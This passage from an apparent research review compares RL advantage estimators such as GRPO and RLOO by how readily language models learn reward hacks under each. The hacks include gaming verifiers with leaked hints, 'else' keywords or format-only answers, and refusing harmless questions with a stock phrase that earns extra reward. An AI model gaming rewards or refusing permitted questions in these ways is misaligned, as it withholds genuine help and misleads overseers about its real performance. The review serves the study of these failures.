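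When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, one heavily penalized rollout makes the standard deviation so large that its own advantage stays limited, while the other rollouts end up above the group average. In a group with four exploits and four failures, if an audit catches one exploit, that exploit gets an advantage of −2.42 and each of the other three gets +0.59. Averaged over the possible audits, the push toward the exploit is +0.016 with the division and −0.25 without it.

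The two training runs differed in the same direction. Both started with exploits in about a quarter of rollouts. In the last ten steps, exploits appeared in 19.1% of rollouts with standard-deviation scaling and 0.8% without it. There was only one run of each kind, and 40 steps may be too few to reach the final levels. Even so, the difference is good evidence that the choice of estimator can determine whether a penalty works.

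Li and colleagues also dropped the division by the standard deviation in three Countdown-Code runs that audited the groups with the fewest passes first. Exploits again fell to at most 0.12% of rollouts. Late in training, the share of correct responses was 4 to 11 percentage points higher than with the division, although the responses were also longer. All the reported runs without the division used audits, so they do not show whether dropping it would slow an exploit that nobody penalizes.

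### What the expected push predicts

The audit experiments also test how well the expected push predicts the outcome of training. For 39 runs, Li and colleagues calculated the total advantage that each audit design would give exploits at the start. A negative total predicted that exploits would fall below 2% of rollouts, and a positive total predicted that they would stay at 10% or more. The prediction was right for 33 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded it in advance.

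The sign of the total push was more informative than its size. One audit rule made the total more negative than auditing the groups with the fewest passes first did. But in a run that started with more exploits, that rule left them at 47.8% of rollouts, compared with 31.3% when the groups with the fewest passes were audited first.

Designs with the same expected update can train differently. In one design, Li and colleagues audited a random sample of groups and enlarged the resulting changes in the advantages so that the average update matched a full audit. In Countdown-Code, the full audit's final accuracy on new problems was within about two percentage points of that of the method that starts with the fewest passes. The random version finished 8.0 to 11.5 points below that method in the three seeds, although it also reduced exploits to about 2% or less. Sampling groups with few passes more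 often, while keeping the expected update the same, recovered most of the lost accuracy in the one run they tried. They have not identified which part of the randomness lowers accuracy.

The same may be true of advantage estimators with equal expected updates, such as RLOO and PPO with λ = 1 and no normalization, so one might make more honest progress before onset than the other.

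## Experiments that compare estimators on exploitable rewards

Few published experiments train the same model with different estimators on a reward it can exploit. In the most direct comparison of RLOO and GRPO, RLOO led to more exploitation. The formulas predict the opposite when a pass is worth one point, but in this experiment the exploit earned at least four points more than any other response.

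### A refusal phrase with an extreme reward

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao and colleagues train the 2-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model that reads images and text. Each prompt pairs an image with a question. The model should answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones, but the reward is the same for both. The exact response "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request" earns +5, and most other responses earn −1.

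A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged the trained models' responses. It counted unnecessary refusals and generic answers as reward hacking, but not correct refusals of risky questions.

| Algorithm | Responses judged to be reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% across the three sizes |
| RLOO | 67–68% across the three sizes |
| DAPO | 67.2% at 2B, 48.5% at 4B, 45.5% at 8B |

Yao and colleagues explain that GRPO's normalization dilutes extreme rewards, which slows the spread of the phrase, whereas RLOO keeps their full size in the update. The 2B model's training curves fit this account, with RLOO reaching a high reward first, followed by DAPO and then GRPO. They attribute DAPO's improvement with model size to its clipping, which can use different upper and lower limits. They advise choosing GRPO when the reward may be unreliable and avoiding RLOO when the reward is exploitable.

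### Testing the explanation against the reward scale

The explanation agrees with the crossover derived earlier. The runs used groups of 8, for which a lone exploit gets a larger advantage under RLOO than under GRPO once it earns more than 2.65 points above the rest. The exact phrase earns 6 points more than an ordinary short answer. However, the full reward also gives +1 to responses that contain "sorry" or "cannot" without the exact phrase, so the model can reach the exploit in two stages:

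| Group of 8 | Advantage of the best response under RLOO | Under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| One exact phrase, seven ordinary answers | 6 | 2.65 |
| One near-miss, seven ordinary answers | 2 | 2.65 |
| One exact phrase, seven near-misses | 4 | 2.65 |

GRPO thus reinforces the first near-miss slightly more than RLOO does, while RLOO reinforces the exact phrase more. A length penalty of half a point for every five words beyond the first 15 widens the gap. A 100-word answer earns −9.5, 14.5 points less than the refusal, and only RLOO keeps that full difference in its advantages.

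The size of the advantages may not fully explain why GRPO exploited less. The KL penalty may also have kept it closer to the starting model. Yao and colleagues set the KL coefficient to 0.04, 40 times the default in the LeetCode runs of Deng and colleagues. In groups that mix exact phrases with ordinary short answers, the standard deviation of the rewards is between 2 and 3 points, so dividing by it makes the penalty two to three times as strong relative to the reward. All runs used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. An optimizer such as AdamW can cancel a common difference in scale, but not a change in the balance between the reward and the penalty. The RLOO runs also subtracted the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO normally adds it to the loss.

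The DAPO results are harder to explain by how advantages are computed. DAPO divides by the group's standard deviation just as GRPO does, yet at 2B its hacking rate matched RLOO's and was at least 14 points above GRPO's. Something other than the advantage formula can therefore produce a gap as large as the one between RLOO and GRPO. DAPO's listed settings have a single clip range of 0.2, with no separate upper limit, so it is unclear whether its clipping explains the improvement at larger model sizes.

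Chance is another possible explanation. Yao and colleagues list no seeds and report one rate for each algorithm and size. With 500 test questions, the sampling error of each rate is only about 2 points, but two training runs with identical settings could differ by much more.

It is also unclear whether the algorithms differ in how quickly hacking grows or in the level it finally reaches. A model that refused every question would have a hacking rate close to the share of harmless questions, because refusing the risky ones is correct. That share was 75% in a related test set. RLOO stayed at 67–68% at every model size, and DAPO had the same rate at 2B, which is consistent with these models having already collapsed into constant refusal. GRPO might have reached the same point with more training, since training made only two passes over 500 prompts and Yao and colleagues do not show that GRPO's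 hacking rate had levelled off.

The exploit probably wasn't rare either. Yao and colleagues do not report how often the models produced the phrase before reinforcement learning, but it is a stock refusal, and they had first fine-tuned the models on 18,000 examples. In their other safety experiments, the data for this fine-tuning step included short refusals of risky questions. Near-misses containing "sorry" or "cannot" were therefore probably common from the start.

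The results support avoiding RLOO when an exploit can earn several points more than everything else and the trainer does not rescale the rewards, but not whenever a reward is exploitable. The experiment provides little evidence about verifiers that give exploits and honest solutions the same reward. It also cannot show whether GRPO allows more honest progress before onset, because a normal, helpful answer earned −1. Yao and colleagues used more realistic rewards in their other experiments, but trained those models only with GRPO.

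### Loopholes worth one point

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models with both RLOO and GRPO on rewards of 1 or 0, although their aim was to detect exploits. Their method, TRACE, cuts off a model's reasoning at different points and tests whether the model can already give an answer that earns the reward. A model that exploits a loophole can usually do this much earlier than one that has to solve the problem.

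In the mathematics tasks, either the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number, or the verifier accepted any negative number. In the programming tasks, either the prompt contained a solution or the verifier accepted any program containing the keyword `else`.

Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments with RLOO, then repeated one with GRPO on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They again found that as the reward rose, the model could earn it from less and less reasoning. The model learned the loophole under both estimators, but Wang and colleagues don't report exploit rates side by side. Onset times would also be difficult to compare, because they trained each model until it earned more with the loophole than a comparable model earned without it. The programming runs used two rollouts per prompt, for which RLOO and GRPO give identical advantages. The mathematics runs used five,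 so a lone success would have an advantage of 1 under RLOO and 2 under GRPO.

The study is more informative about the end point under RLOO. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues made the hint harder to use by replacing an answer such as 12 with a calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a nearly perfect reward within a few training steps when the hint gave the answer directly. It took longer when the hint needed one, two or three steps of calculation, but the reward approached 1.0 in every case. A model also learned to exploit the hint when only about 25% of the training problems had one. Leaving out division by the standard deviation therefore did not remove the pressure toward these exploits. Wang and colleagues do not report the starting frequencies, but use of the direct hint spread so quickly that the model must have used it often from the beginning.

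*Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) compares the estimators on a different kind of imperfect reward, feedback from another AI model, using agents that search the web and write answers. RLOO reached a higher reward than GRPO with the other settings unchanged, and its agent wrote longer sequences and read more web pages. Removing GRPO's length and standard-deviation normalization brought no clear gain. The paper attributes RLOO's lead to its use of fresh samples for each update. This is plausible because RLOO's advantages are almost the same as those of GRPO without standard-deviation scaling, so the advantage formula cannot account for a large gap between them. But the experiment did not count exploits, so RLOO's higher reward could reflect either better research or more exploitation of the AI judge.

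*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, also advises readers to expect only a small difference between RLOO and GRPO at reasonable group sizes, with RLOO "slightly cleaner, not different in kind." This judgement comes from experience with ordinary training, and the guide does not test it on an exploitable reward.

### A reward for format alone

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou compares several estimators and also trains with a deliberately bad verifier, but never combines the two. All runs use OLMo-2-0425-1B on GSM8K, with groups of 8.

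The estimator comparison described earlier used an accurate verifier and found only small differences. One of its variants divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. If the verifier had a loophole, this could matter a great deal, because dividing by the mean gives a lone success in a group of 8 an advantage of 7, compared with 2.65 under GRPO.

The bad verifier checks only whether the response has the required tags around its reasoning and answer, so a well-formatted wrong answer is an exploit. Hou used only standard GRPO to train with this reward. The share of correctly formatted responses rose to 97%. Accuracy was 18.3% before training and ended at 26.0% and 22.5% in the two runs, compared with 44.4% under the accurate verifier.

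This exploit was already the most common behaviour before training, when 94.2% of responses had the right format and 75.9% had the right format but a wrong answer. Running the other variants on this reward would have compared how they treat the few badly formatted responses, not how they amplify a rare success.

Another of Hou's experiments is closer to the rare case. When the prompt contained only the question, the untrained model solved 0.23% of problems, or about 0.6 per step of 256 rollouts. After 80 steps of GRPO, accuracy was 8.9% with one seed and 1.3% with the other. These were honest solutions, but a rare exploit would earn the same reward. Because accuracy differed sevenfold between runs that differed only in seed, researchers could learn almost nothing from a single run per estimator about how the estimator affects growth from such a low frequency.

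### Random rewards

Random rewards can reveal whether an algorithm pushes the model in some direction by itself, although they offer nothing to exploit. Shao and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* that GRPO could improve Qwen2.5-Math models on mathematics even when the rewards carried no useful information. They suggest that GRPO amplifies behaviour the model already prefers. One such behaviour in these models is writing solutions in the style of Python code without running them, which is associated with higher accuracy.

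In a 2025 web post, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four algorithms by training Qwen2.5-Math 7B on the MATH dataset with RLOO, PPO, GRPO and REBEL, a method that fits changes in log-probability to differences in reward. With random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL but changed considerably under PPO and GRPO. GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another.

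Oertell and colleagues attribute the changes to heuristics such as clipping and normalization. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cannot cause an average drift here. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, prove that GRPO's advantages are symmetric around zero when a fair coin decides each reward, so without clipping the expected update is zero. Dividing does make the random updates larger. In groups of 8, a typical advantage is about 1 in size under GRPO and 0.53 under RLOO. One would expect opposite results from two seeds if GRPO simply took larger random steps.

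Clipping can shift probability towards common tokens if the trainer makes several updates from one batch. With the usual upper limit of 1.2 times the old probability, a token at 0.1 reaches its limit at 0.12, but a token at 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08 because a probability can't exceed 1. Oertell and colleagues found a bias of this kind in a simple task with two actions that earned the same reward on average. GRPO tended to favour the action that was more likely at the start, whereas plain policy gradient did not.

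This task resembles the competition between a common honest solution and a rare exploit with the same average reward. The bias would favour the honest solution at first, but would favour the exploit if the exploit became more common. It would also depend on the clipping settings and the number of updates per batch, not on the baseline. Experiments with Lean proofs by He and colleagues suggest a bias in the opposite direction, since additional updates on each batch helped unlikely proofs.

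*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that GRPO with random rewards and equal upper and lower clipping limits reduced the entropy, or variety, of responses from three base models of different families. Lower variety could make a rare exploit harder to discover, but the experiments did not track any rare behaviour.

Chen and colleagues later disputed that clipping explains the gains in accuracy, arguing that it makes the model more confident but does not teach it which answers are correct. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They attribute the gains to more accurate models producing fewer wrong answers that could earn a reward by chance.

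*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that training runs with the same number of wrongly rewarded answers can still produce different gains. Two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B were trained on identical stored responses with identical random rewards, and the later checkpoint gained more on average. Its results also varied widely between runs. In one set of 16 runs, the average gain was 4.5 points, but the best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. With only two or three seeds, researchers could easily miss such a run or mistake it for a typical effect of the algorithm.

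The comparison by Oertell and colleagues is therefore weak evidence that RLOO and GRPO differ systematically. Even if RLOO follows the expected reward more faithfully, that does not protect against an exploit that the verifier accepts.

### What the published comparisons cover

The table also includes three experiments from the previous section in which the estimator changed the outcome: Wang's prediction bonus in ALFWorld, Yu's length penalty on GSM8K, and Li and colleagues' random audits in Countdown-Code.

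| Study | Estimators | Reward | Exploit at the start | Runs per estimator | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | GRPO, RLOO, DAPO | +5, +1 or −1, minus a length penalty | Not reported, probably common | No seeds listed | Not shown |
| Wang and colleagues (TRACE) | RLOO, and GRPO on one model | 1 or 0 | Not reported | Not reported | Reward near 1 in the runs with hints |
| Hou, format only | GRPO | 1 or 0 | 76% | 2 | Stopped at 80 steps, with reward near its maximum |
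| Oertell and colleagues | RLOO, REBEL, PPO, GRPO | Random | No exploit | At least 2 for GRPO | Does not apply |
| Wang, prediction bonus | GRPO with and without std, RLOO, REINFORCE++, PPO | 10 for success, bonuses of at most 0.1 in total | Bonus available at every step | Mostly 1 | GRPO collapsed |
| Yu, length penalty | GRPO with and without std | 1 for a correct answer, minus up to 0.3 for length | 28% wrong answers | 4 with std, 1 without | Not shown |
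| Li and colleagues, random audits | GRPO with and without std | 1.2 for a pass, about −5.9 if caught | About 25% | 1 | Stopped at 40 steps |

No study in the table starts with an exploit known to occur in fewer than 1% of rollouts. None compares exploit rates under RLOO and GRPO when exploits and honest solutions earn the same reward and no audit penalizes the exploit. PPO and REINFORCE++ appear together only in Wang's experiment, where the exploit earns a small bonus but fails the main task. No comparison on code or mathematics seems to include PPO or REINFORCE++ and count exploits that the verifier fully rewards. Hu and colleagues base their claim that GRPO is more prone to reward hacking than REINFORCE++ on KL divergence rather than a count of exploits.

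The studies with the best replication do not fill these gaps because they trained only with GRPO. Deng and colleagues used ten seeds for each training setup they evaluated, and Moya and colleagues used five.

The missing experiment would be feasible for a research group. According to Deng and colleagues, one LeetCode run with Qwen3-4B takes about 49 A100 GPU-hours. Ten seeds for each of five estimators would therefore take about 2,450 GPU-hours, plus the compute for PPO's critic. With Qwen3-0.6B, the total would be about 670 GPU-hours. Deng and colleagues used about 9,000 GPU-hours to produce their whole dataset.

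Such an experiment would have to tune the learning rate separately for each estimator. Deng and colleagues used a rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵ for most of their runs. In the setup that used 3 × 10⁻⁵, the median onset was the same however they split the ten runs into halves, probably because most of these runs never reached onset and were counted as reaching it at the last step. If lowering the learning rate this much can keep exploits in the minority for a whole run, an estimator that merely takes smaller steps could look safe unless the comparison also measures honest progress before onset.
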